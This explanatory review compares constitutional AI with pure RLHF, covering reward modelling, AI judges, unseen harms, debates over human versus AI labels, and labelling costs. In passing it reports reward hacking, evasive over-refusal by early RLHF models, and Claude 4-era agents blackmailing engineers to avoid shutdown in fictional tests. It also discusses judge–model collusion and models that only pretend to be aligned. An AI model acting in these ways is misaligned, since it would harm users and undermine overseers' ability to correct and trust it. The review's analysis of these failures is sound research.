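# Constitutional AI and pure RLHF compared: the cost of supervision and the handling of new kinds of harm

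## How human feedback and constitutional AI train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutional AI both train a language model to give useful answers and avoid harmful ones. Both start with a model that has already learned to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they chose. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, people instead write a short list of principles, and a language model uses the list to judge which answers are harmful.

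The two methods share most of their training process, so they are harder to compare than their names suggest. Switching from RLHF to constitutional AI changes who judges harm and puts the standards in writing. Developers may widen the range of training situations at the same time. Any of these changes can happen without the others. If a study finds that constitutional AI costs less, or better handles a harm that nobody labelled, only one of these changes may be responsible.

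### Learning from people's choices

Pretraining, the first pass over a mass of text, teaches a model to continue text, not to act as an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. RLHF therefore begins with a model that has had some practice at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers provided this practice for the InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 by continuing its training on this much smaller set.

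The next step is to collect preference labels, each a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two answers at every turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. To collect helpfulness labels, the researchers asked for the more helpful answer. To collect harm labels, they asked workers to write red-team prompts, which try to draw something harmful out of the model, and to pick the *more harmful* answer, which was then counted as the worse of the pair. The researchers largely relied on the workers' intuitions about what "harmful" meant.

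Such labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The next component, the reward model, allows for this by treating each choice as a matter of probability. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

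P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater preferred (the winner) and y_l is the other answer (the loser). The reward model gives each answer y a single score, r(x, y). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by two points, its chance is 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between the scores.

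Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice the training procedure minimises the following loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If the reward model already scores the preferred answer two points above the other, the loss is 0.13 and the pair causes little adjustment, but if it scores that answer two points below, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is much larger. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small added layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. To get more comparisons from each prompt, OpenAI's team had contractors rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

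The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model in training writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person takes part in this loop, which can run over far more prompts than people ever labelled. The algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

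over prompts x and the answers y that the model writes. The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a number, zero or above, that sets how much the difference counts. An answer that training has made ten times likelier than it was at the start loses 2.3β points. Averaged over the model's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β ties the model to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score. Anthropic's team set β at 0.001 and thought that the penalty might be unnecessary altogether.

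The argument for a penalty is that a reward model approximates human judgment, and is reliable only on text similar to its training examples. Anthropic's team found one such failure with a question about how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other answer was fluent and detailed but subtly wrong, and the reward model scored it much higher. The team suspected that this answer was out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, because researchers had written both answers by hand, whereas the reward model had learned only from answers written by models.

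Reinforcement learning tends to exploit such errors, because it trains the language model to give answers that score highly, including ones the reward model overrates. To measure this, the team split its comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained a language model against one and checked its answers with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the reward model not used in training giving lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

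In pure RLHF, people supply the preference labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's early 2022 system fits this definition, but InstructGPT fits it less well because its training prioritized helpfulness to the user when the two conflicted. Evasiveness was a marked fault of Anthropic's models. On sensitive subjects, they often refused without engaging with the request or explaining the objection. The labels largely explain this, because "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a red-team prompt, and a model need only learn to recognize harmful requests to produce it.

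### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant that was not evasive, without any human labels of harm. They first fine-tuned the model, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

The first stage needs a model that readily follows instructions, so the researchers used one they had trained by RLHF on helpfulness labels alone. Such a model also helps with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the advice is made up). The researchers then add a prewritten instruction to identify ways in which this answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes in its critique that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers then use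 another prewritten instruction to have the model remove all such content from its answer. In its revision, the model advises strongly against the hack, citing the neighbour's privacy and the risk of legal trouble.

The researchers keep the user's request and the revision and discard the steps in between. The result looks like an ordinary exchange in which a user makes a harmful request and receives a reasoned refusal.

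In this stage, a "principle" is a pair of instructions, one asking for a critique and one for a revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them, many quite similar and general, others aimed at particular kinds of harm. They ran the critique and revision cycle four times on each red-team prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. Because the model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, they added a few worked examples to the prompt. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep the new model useful.

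In the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Each further revision scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness on reward models fitted to human labels. When the researchers skipped the critiques and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions that followed were still generally less harmful than the original answers. At that size, the gain came mostly from the model's ability to rewrite on request. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

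Fine-tuning on revisions also prepares the model for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model produces, so a model that already produces some harmless, well-explained refusals has less to discover by trial and error.

### The AI judge and its labels

The second stage is RLHF with a language model, instead of a crowdworker, as the judge. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and the judge compares them. The judge receives the conversation, the two answers, and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16 written for comparisons. One of these principles is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Drawing a new principle for every comparison gave a noticeably more robust reward model than using a single principle throughout.

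In the basic version, the judge model's prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers read the probabilities that the model gives to A and B as the next token, without having it write a verdict. They rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to one. If the model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.1, the label is 75% for A and 25% for B. This is called a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

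Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, use soft labels too and fit the reward model to them with a cross-entropy loss. For two answers, with p as the label's probability for A and r_A and r_B as the scores, that comes to

loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

With p = 1, this is the pairwise loss of ordinary RLHF. With p = 0.75, the loss is lowest when A's score leads by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points, and widening the gap further raises it. With a hard label, a wider gap in favor of the preferred response always lowers the loss, even when the choice was close.

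Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones in the experiments of Bai and colleagues, who suspect the reason is calibration. A judge is well calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives one answer an 80% chance of being better, that answer is better about 80% of the time. The judge's probabilities came reasonably close to this on a set of test questions. A label of 55% therefore carries real information about a doubtful case, and rounding it up to 100% trains the reward model to be overconfident.

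In a variant of the method, the judge wrote out its reasoning about the two answers before choosing between them, which made its choices more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the probabilities that followed were almost always close to 0 or 1 and no longer measured uncertainty. Models trained on these labels drifted towards extreme answers. The researchers could have recovered graded labels by sampling several chains of reasoning for each comparison, but they chose a remedy that needed less computation. They clamped the probabilities, first to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more.

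An unclamped label of 99% pulls the scores towards a gap of 4.6 points, while a label clamped to 60% pulls them towards a gap of 0.4. The clamp keeps the direction of the judge's choice but discards nearly all of its apparent confidence. Bai and colleagues present these comparisons as qualitative observations from their training runs, so the range from 40% to 60% is justified only by having worked for their models. According to Lambert, developers now more commonly use a judge that explains its reasoning and then selects an answer than one whose next-word probabilities they read off.

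Once the labels exist, constitutional AI follows the RLHF pipeline, fitting a reward model to the labels and then optimising the language model against it. A reward model fitted to an AI judge's choices can overrate formulaic replies, just as one fitted to people's choices can. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their models became overly harsh towards users or added stock reassurances to most replies to red-team prompts, telling people who had asked about terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

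The 2022 system was also a hybrid. Its reward model learned from a mix of AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, and the process started from a helpful model that was itself trained with human labels. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples and many of the red-team prompts. It is therefore wrong to describe the method as training without human feedback, although it used no human labels of harm.

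### Constitutional AI, RLAIF and a widening term

Bai and colleagues also coined the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", or RLAIF, and Lambert says that using both terms in one title confused people about how they relate. RLAIF is the broader term and means RLHF with a model's preference labels in place of people's, with or without a constitution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, describes the difference in terms of probabilities. RLHF learns from the probability that a human prefers answer y_1 to answer y_2 given the prompt x, while RLAIF learns from the probability that an AI judge does. How good the result can be then depends on how closely the AI judge's probability tracks the human's, and on how the judge's biases affect the model trained on its labels.

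Lee and colleagues use RLAIF without a constitution. They have a general-purpose model judge pairs of answers, either by asking it in effect which is better or by giving it detailed guidance like that given to human annotators. Because the order of the answers can affect the judgment, they present each pair twice, once in each order, and average the results. They also tried a version without a reward model. In that version, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each and then rescaled.

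Choosing between human and AI raters is separate from choosing whether to use written principles. Principles can guide human raters too, and Lambert cites Sparrow, a 2022 dialogue system whose developers used them to make people's judgments more accurate. The critique-and-revision stage of constitutional AI uses a constitution but no preference labels for harm, from people or AI. The two kinds of RLAIF differ partly in degree, though, because detailed guidance for an AI judge starts to resemble a constitution.

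By 2026, the term "constitutional AI" covered much more than the 2022 procedure. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, replacing a list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to produce training data, including example conversations, answers that follow the constitution, and rankings of possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on documents about the constitution, stories about AIs that follow it, and conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, none of which are preference labels.

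The purpose of constitutional AI has also widened. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used it, together with introspective text that models generated, to give three openly available models any of 11 personas, one of them malevolent. The technique works whatever the principles recommend. A result obtained with "constitutional AI" in 2026 may therefore have little to do with the AI judge used in 2022.

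### What makes a harm unseen

No list of red-team prompts is complete, and much of the debate over constitutional AI and pure RLHF concerns what happens outside that list. A harm is unseen if its topic, setting or form is new to the prompts, answers and labels used to teach the model about harm. This definition leaves out pretraining text, which covers so much that few harms are likely to be wholly absent from it.

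A harm is new in topic when its whole category is missing from the prompts and labels. For example, if a developer's red-team prompts cover violence, fraud and hate speech but not eating disorders, a request for ways to hide extreme weight loss from a doctor would be new in topic.

A harm is new in setting when the wrong is familiar but the model meets it in a different role, as happened with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues report that, at the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training consisted of chat with a user, without tools such as an email account. Models placed in fictional scenarios as agents that could use tools sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The reward model of that period, which was supposed to correct the model being trained, was also a poor guide to good behaviour in that setting.

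A harm is new in form when only the wording of the request has changed. A user might repeat the wifi request as a scene in a story, with an experienced technician showing an apprentice how to get into the neighbour's network. Anyone who could follow a direct answer could also follow the instructions in the story.

A harm can be new in more than one of these ways. Whether it is new depends on the training set, so a harm absent from one model's training data may be common in another's.

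Saying that a method "covers" a harm can mean either that the judge or reward model recognises it, and so marks the harmful answer as the worse of two, or that the trained model behaves well when the occasion arises. In the wifi example, the helpful model recommended the hacking app, but when asked for a critique a moment later, it correctly identified what was wrong with doing so. The first stage of constitutional AI exists to close this gap between recognising a harm and avoiding it.

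A model that refuses every sensitive question will also respond harmlessly to many requests whose danger it could not identify. A better judge does not guarantee a better model either, because during training it evaluates only the model's responses to the training prompts. If none of those prompts puts the model in charge of an email account, a judge that would rate blackmail by email as harmful can help only if the model generalizes from what it learned elsewhere.

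## Three views on replacing human judgments of harm

To deal with harms that nobody labelled, some researchers argue for finding a better judge, others for keeping people involved in the judging, and others for changing what the model learns from. They disagree partly because they see labels differently. Bai and colleagues see labels as a laborious way to convey a standard that people could write down. Some critics of AI feedback see a human label as a check from outside the model, or as a decision that belongs to people. Kutasov and colleagues put more weight on whether a model learns the reasons for good behaviour and trains in enough different situations.

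### AI labels and written principles

The argument for having a model supervise harm is based on models' existing ability to recognise some harms. When asked for a critique, the model in the wifi example identified what was wrong with its own advice. If models can recognise most harms this way, crowdworkers who label them are largely supplying knowledge the models already have. Bai and colleagues thought in 2022 that large models might already be approaching crowdworkers' performance at identifying harmful behaviour.

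Models should also get better at recognizing harm as they become more capable, whereas human raters don't improve at the same pace. A crowdworker can tell that an insult is harmful but may miss a security hole in a long computer program that a more capable AI judge might notice. Bai and colleagues expect this benefit only if the judge's abilities keep up with those of the model it supervises and the judge stays aligned with its developers' goals. The second condition is demanding because it assumes the judge already has the quality that training aims to produce in the model.

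A further premise is that principles apply more generally than labels. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI training with the work of judges in court and argues that extending RLHF to every new circumstance would be prohibitively expensive. The difficulty is that a label records a preference without the reason for it. Suppose a rater prefers a response that refuses to help hack a neighbour's wifi. The rater may have preferred it because it protected the neighbour's privacy, discouraged a crime or sounded more polite, and the label fits all three explanations equally well. More labels would rule some of them out, but only for the kinds of request that raters see. A principle against helping people invade others' privacy states the reason, so an AI judge can apply the principle to a request to track a former partner's phone, even if no rater saw a request like it.

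Principles are also easier to change. If developers decide their model has become too accusatory, they can rewrite a principle and have the judge label the answers again. With human raters, they would have to explain the new policy and collect new labels. Caputo adds that a single judge may apply a principle more consistently than many people, who get tired and understand words differently. But the differences between people can be useful, because someone with an unusual reading of a principle may notice an edge case that a consistent judge would miss.

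How broadly a principle applies depends on how well the judge understands its words. Caputo borrows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The word "vehicles" gets its meaning from examples, and the rule alone doesn't settle whether it covers a skateboard. Similarly, a judge told to choose whatever is good for humanity will interpret that phrase using its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others. Developers may not discover which ones until the model is in use. A principle can cover harms that no rater labelled, but the judge still relies on examples in its pretraining text.

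The last premise is that people can inspect a short text. Anyone can read and criticise a list of 16 principles, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can summarise their combined effect even when developers publish them. Bai and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles for an AI, although they can leave them hidden or implicit. Publishing the principles shows what the developers aimed for but not how the judge applied them in thousands of comparisons. The researchers themselves warn that automated supervision might obscure decisions, and that developers who need less human feedback might release models people have barely tested.

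On these premises, people should write and revise the principles and leave the labelling of harm to an AI judge. This is only a partial break with RLHF, which already leaves the scoring to a reward model. Bai and colleagues describe removing nearly all human input on harm as an extreme test. Their long-term goal was to make human supervision as effective as possible by replacing a mass of labels with a small amount of careful oversight. Lee and colleagues' work supports the claim about AI labels but doesn't depend on the claim about principles, because their judge needs no constitution.

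### The case for human judgment

The case for keeping people as the judges of harm draws on several works, some by people who do not oppose AI labels. One argument is that an AI judge may have the same blind spots as the model it trains, particularly if both come from the same pretrained model. Suppose each fails to recognise 10 harms in every 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only about 1 harm in 100, but if they fail on exactly the same harms, the judge will catch none of the model's 10 mistakes.

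Simple agreement is a poor measure of this overlap, because two accurate models agree most of the time even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors are unrelated. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If they share half of their mistakes, they agree in 90% of cases and k is 0.44. If they share all their mistakes, k is 1. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by using the models' probabilities and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

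They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, though on knowledge questions, not judgments of harm. If the same is true of harms, a better judge may help less than its accuracy suggests. If a model and a judge each miss 20 harms in 100, independently, both will miss about 4. If later versions each miss only 5, but the same 5, the number missed by both rises from about 4 to 5. Choosing a judge from another developer would not help much if all leading models made the same mistakes.

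Training can then spread the judge's errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes how this could happen in medicine. If a judge rewards an answer despite a clinical error, training on its scores may make the error more common. The scores can keep rising while the quality of care levels off or falls. A reward model fitted to human labels can cause the same problem, as the fluent but wrong answer about American elections showed. The argument for using human judges is that their mistakes are likely to differ from the model's, so a human check has some chance of exposing the problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that a judge struggled with the same issues a model of similar ability had failed to resolve.

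This argument applies only to harms that a judge misses even when asked about them directly. The model in the wifi example recognized the harm when asked. Supporters of AI labels can accept that shared blind spots exist and still argue that most of a model's bad answers come from failing to use what it knows.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) extend the worry about shared failures to whole training methods. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once in only one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai compare seven training methods on seven conditions that might make them fail. Four of these conditions threaten both RLHF and RLAIF, including models that only pretend to be aligned and tasks in which checking an answer is about as hard as producing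 it. A fifth, extreme or sudden growth in capability, affects the two methods differently. People can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own abilities, whereas an AI judge might be too weak to assess the next generation of models if capability jumps suddenly.

RLAIF also has a weakness that RLHF lacks, which is that the judge and the model in training might collude. For example, the judge might reward answers that serve a goal both models share but their developers oppose. Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration that AI feedback works when the judge is much weaker than the model it trains. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It raises a serious objection to relying on AI feedback alone but offers little support for relying on human feedback alone.

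#### What a human label contributes

People may have something to contribute even where an AI judge is accurate. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for human raters. In *extension*, raters apply the developers' own standards to cases the developers have no time to judge, and the developers can overrule any label they disagree with. In *evidence*, raters provide information, about facts or about what a community thinks, that developers would be irrational to ignore. In *authority*, raters have some right to decide, so their choice gives developers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not there is a correct answer.

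Developers should recruit raters differently for each of these roles, ask them different questions and treat their disagreements differently, as this summary of Coyne's account shows.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Usually as a sign of error |
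| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | As something to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

Developers of RLHF systems have used human labels in more than one of these ways. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers chose raters partly for agreeing with them and said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's early 2022 system is closer to evidence because its crowdworkers decided for themselves what "harmful" meant.

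An AI judge can most easily take over extension, because developers can check its labels against their own opinions and correct them. It can also provide evidence, since its training text contains a lot about facts and what people find offensive. But its labels only predict what people would choose, while people's actual choices are direct evidence. When a new kind of harm appears, the people it affects may notice before anyone has written much about it. Coyne makes a related point from standpoint epistemology, the theory that what people know depends partly on their social position. Often only people in the right position can foresee how a decision will harm them, so a varied group of raters should identify a wider range of harms.

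Authority is harder to replace because accuracy isn't enough. A model that perfectly predicted every vote still couldn't replace the election. Coyne gives the example of whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 American presidential election. Who won is a matter of fact, but refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so Coyne recommends giving the public a say in whether the assistant should answer.

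This argument supports human judgment, but not RLHF as developers usually practise it. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has any authority just from doing the job. For raters to have authority, they would have to represent the public as a group, and developers would have to agree to be bound by their choices. Developers who claim to defer to independent raters while still controlling the results may also appear to shift responsibility for harm onto the raters.

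People could exercise a right to decide by writing the principles instead of labelling answers. In collective constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, and the AI judge extends that group's judgment to particular cases. In the original method, the developers' principles extend their own preferences, and the judge interprets those principles using evidence from its training text. Coyne warns that mixing extension and evidence is often incoherent in ordinary RLHF, because the labels may aim at two different standards. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that AI constitutions don't come from a democratic process and that no independent body settles disputes over their meaning.

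### Reasons and varied situations

The blackmail cases suggest that even correct labels may not be enough when a model meets a situation its training never covered. Kutasov and colleagues argue that developers can't list every situation in which a model might do harm. They think that where safety training doesn't cover a situation well, models tend to fall back on patterns from pretraining, including those in science fiction about AIs that behave badly. If this is right, a model's behaviour in such situations may depend little on the labels it trained on, whether humans or an AI supplied them.

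Examples of good behaviour may not be enough to fix this. A transcript in which an assistant declines to blackmail someone could teach a general respect for other people or just a habit of leaving certain emails alone. If the assistant also explains why it is wrong to coerce someone with private information, even to prevent its own shutdown, the transcript fits the narrower lesson less well. Kutasov and colleagues came to believe that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best.

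This resembles the argument that principles generalise where labels don't, but it is about the model being trained rather than its judge. In the reinforcement learning stage of the 2022 method, only the judge received the principles, so it might have scored an answer lower for a good reason that the model had no direct way to learn.

Kutasov and colleagues also argue for variety in training, because a model whose safety training consists only of chat may learn to behave well only in chat. Even small changes can help, such as describing tools that the model doesn't need for the task. Developers have been rapidly expanding the range of tasks they use to train models' capabilities, so safety training that once covered most uses may no longer do so.

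These premises imply that the source of a label matters less than whether training conveys reasons and covers a wide range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues don't state this conclusion explicitly, and their study doesn't compare human with AI labels. They aren't defending pure RLHF either, since models wrote most of the training material they recommend, with the constitution as a guide. They also say that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning. A model might still learn to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, so it matters whether the judge, human or AI, can tell when an answer deserves a reward.

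#### Rules, judgment and precedent

People who agree that a model should learn reasons still disagree about how much to leave to its judgment. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* quotes a passage in which Anthropic contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with good judgment and sound values that a model can apply in context. Anthropic mostly chose judgment but kept a few firm prohibitions. It argued in its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that a model can act well in new situations only if it can apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules. In a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed Anthropic's decision to base the constitution on virtue ethics and practical judgment.

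In *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak makes a case for rules. He works on alignment at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. Anthropic's document describes rules as predictable and as making violations easier to spot. Barak thinks this misses one of their main purposes, which is to let people debate what to do, reach a decision and then follow it even if they disagree. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules and principles for its models, has a process for making changes and a log that records them. This case for rules is close to the argument that people have a right to decide, although they would decide on the text of the rules and not on individual answers.

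Barak accepts that character and values matter, especially in new situations, and thinks a model should use moral intuition there, as a human judge would, to interpret people's rules and intentions rather than make up its own rules. Laws have multiplied over time, and Barak can imagine that AI models will need more rules as they face more complex situations. Barak and Anthropic therefore differ in emphasis, over what a model should defer to when its instructions don't cover a situation.

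A third view, between these two, relies on precedent. In *My recent visit to Anthropic* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen, who advised Anthropic on rewriting the constitution, recommends borrowing more from case law. Caputo explains that we need examples to give a rule its content, and the rule to tell which facts in an example matter. Caputo also describes a proposal in which researchers at the University of Washington asked legal experts how an AI should respond to particular requests and what would change their minds. The experts' answer to a question about a mobile game company's legal strategy, for example, might depend on whether many of the players were children. The researchers then had a language model vary such details to produce new cases for members of the public to judge. When Caputo wrote the essay in 2024, nobody had used this approach to train a language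 model.

### Where the views part

Cost matters most to supporters of AI labels, because their case depends on replacing a large amount of paid human work. Few dispute that an AI judge can produce labels faster than a crowdworker, but it is less clear how much of the saving remains after people write the principles, choose the prompts and check the judge's decisions. Defenders of human judgment expect this remaining work to be substantial and to include some decisions that no AI judge could make.

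Tests on familiar harms can show whether AI labels are good enough for everyday use. If AI labels produced clearly worse models on these tests, the case for replacing human raters would be weak. But a good result would not disprove the shared-blind-spot argument, because a judge is least likely to miss familiar harms.

The three views differ more on unseen harms. If principles generalise as their supporters hope, an AI judge should recognise many harms that no rater has labelled. If the judge shares the model's blind spots, it should miss the same harms as the model, and people should catch at least some of them. Kutasov and colleagues are mainly concerned with how the model behaves after training. If they are right, a model may behave badly in a new situation even though its judge would have recognised the harm. Better reasons and more varied training should then help whether the labels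 come from people or from an AI.

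## What preference labels cost

Having an AI judge compare two answers cost about a twelfth as much as paying a person to do it at 2023 prices, and usually a hundredth or less by 2026. Developers save less on a whole training run than those ratios suggest, because harm labels are only one of their expenses. Prices vary widely with the length of the answers and the expertise of the rater.

### An estimate from 2023

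Lee and colleagues priced a single comparison between two summaries of a Reddit post. They used the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4, although their own labels came from Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 for every 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it read and $0.06 for every 1,000 that it wrote. The average prompt, with its instructions, the post and both summaries, came to 830 tokens, and the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. Each comparison took two passes, with the order of the summaries reversed in the second:

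2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = 2 × ($0.0249 + $0.0037) ≈ $0.057

The researchers rounded this to $0.06. Nearly nine-tenths of it paid for reading, and half of it for the second pass.

The human price is based on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 a unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one comparison cost 304/50 × $0.11, or $0.67.

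Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge. The first two omissions understate the cost of human labels, and the third understates the cost of AI labels. Set-up is a larger share of the cost on small jobs. Spending $6,000 on writing and testing the judge's prompt would double the AI bill for 100,000 labels but add only 10% to the bill for a million.

 

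### Prices in 2026

GPT-4's 2023 rates are out of date. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while feedback from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. Human labour costs about the same from year to year, while models keep getting cheaper for a given level of performance.

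*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives prices that show how far token costs have fallen. Its judge, the open model Qwen-3-32B, cost $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written in July 2026, while GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60. At the newer rates, the Reddit comparison would cost about $0.00055, roughly a hundredth of the 2023 figure. Because the two models differ, the drop reflects a cheaper option for buyers rather than a price cut on one product.

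Developers can spend part of that saving on more careful judging. Banerjee and colleagues had their judge compare each pair of answers 32 times and took the majority verdict. On the helpfulness task, the judge wrote nearly 390 tokens each time, compared with 61 in the earlier estimate. A finished example therefore cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, almost all of it for judging.

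They derived the human price of $1.30 from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). That project paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful answers. The $1.30 is therefore the price of a whole conversation, not of one comparison.

Short texts cost much less to label. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid people to identify hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments by answering two yes-or-no questions. The comments in their collection had a median length of 14 words. Human labels cost $0.083 each, including the recruitment platform's fee, and labels from GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001. Both figures exclude the work of designing the guidelines, which the researchers reused as the model's prompt.

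Paying several people to judge each pair raises the price further. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a project that used three annotators per pair, at ¥6.3 a pair. For a prompt with nine answers, it puts human labelling at about ¥150 and AI labelling at ¥0.32. The human figure may be too low, since nine answers make 36 pairs, which would cost about ¥227 at the stated rate.

#### Expert raters

Expert pay can be much higher than all these figures. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advertisement from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with professionals, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Rates differ greatly even within a field. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, Surge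 AI advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026, while Volga Partners advertised $24.

These are hourly rates for varied work, so the price of a label depends on how long the expert needs. If comparing two long answers takes 15 minutes, the label costs $100 from a lawyer paid $400 an hour and $6 at a rate of $24 an hour.

### The 2022 comparisons at each price

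For the original constitutional AI system, Bai and colleagues had a model make 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The table shows what that many labels would cost at each of the rates above.

| Source of the rates | Task | Human label | AI label | All by people | All by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | Comparing two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | $122,000 | $11,000 |
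| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026 | Preference labels in general | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 | $183,000 to over $1.8 million | Under $1,830 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Helpfulness conversations | $1.30 | $0.0102 | $238,000 | $1,900 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, 2026 | Classifying short comments | $0.083 | $0.001 | $15,000 | $180 |

None of these rates comes from comparing answers to red-team prompts, so the totals give only a rough idea of the saving. They probably overstate it, because a developer who had to pay people would have bought fewer labels. People wrote only 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335. Human labels for the human-written prompts alone would have cost about $42,000 at $1 each.

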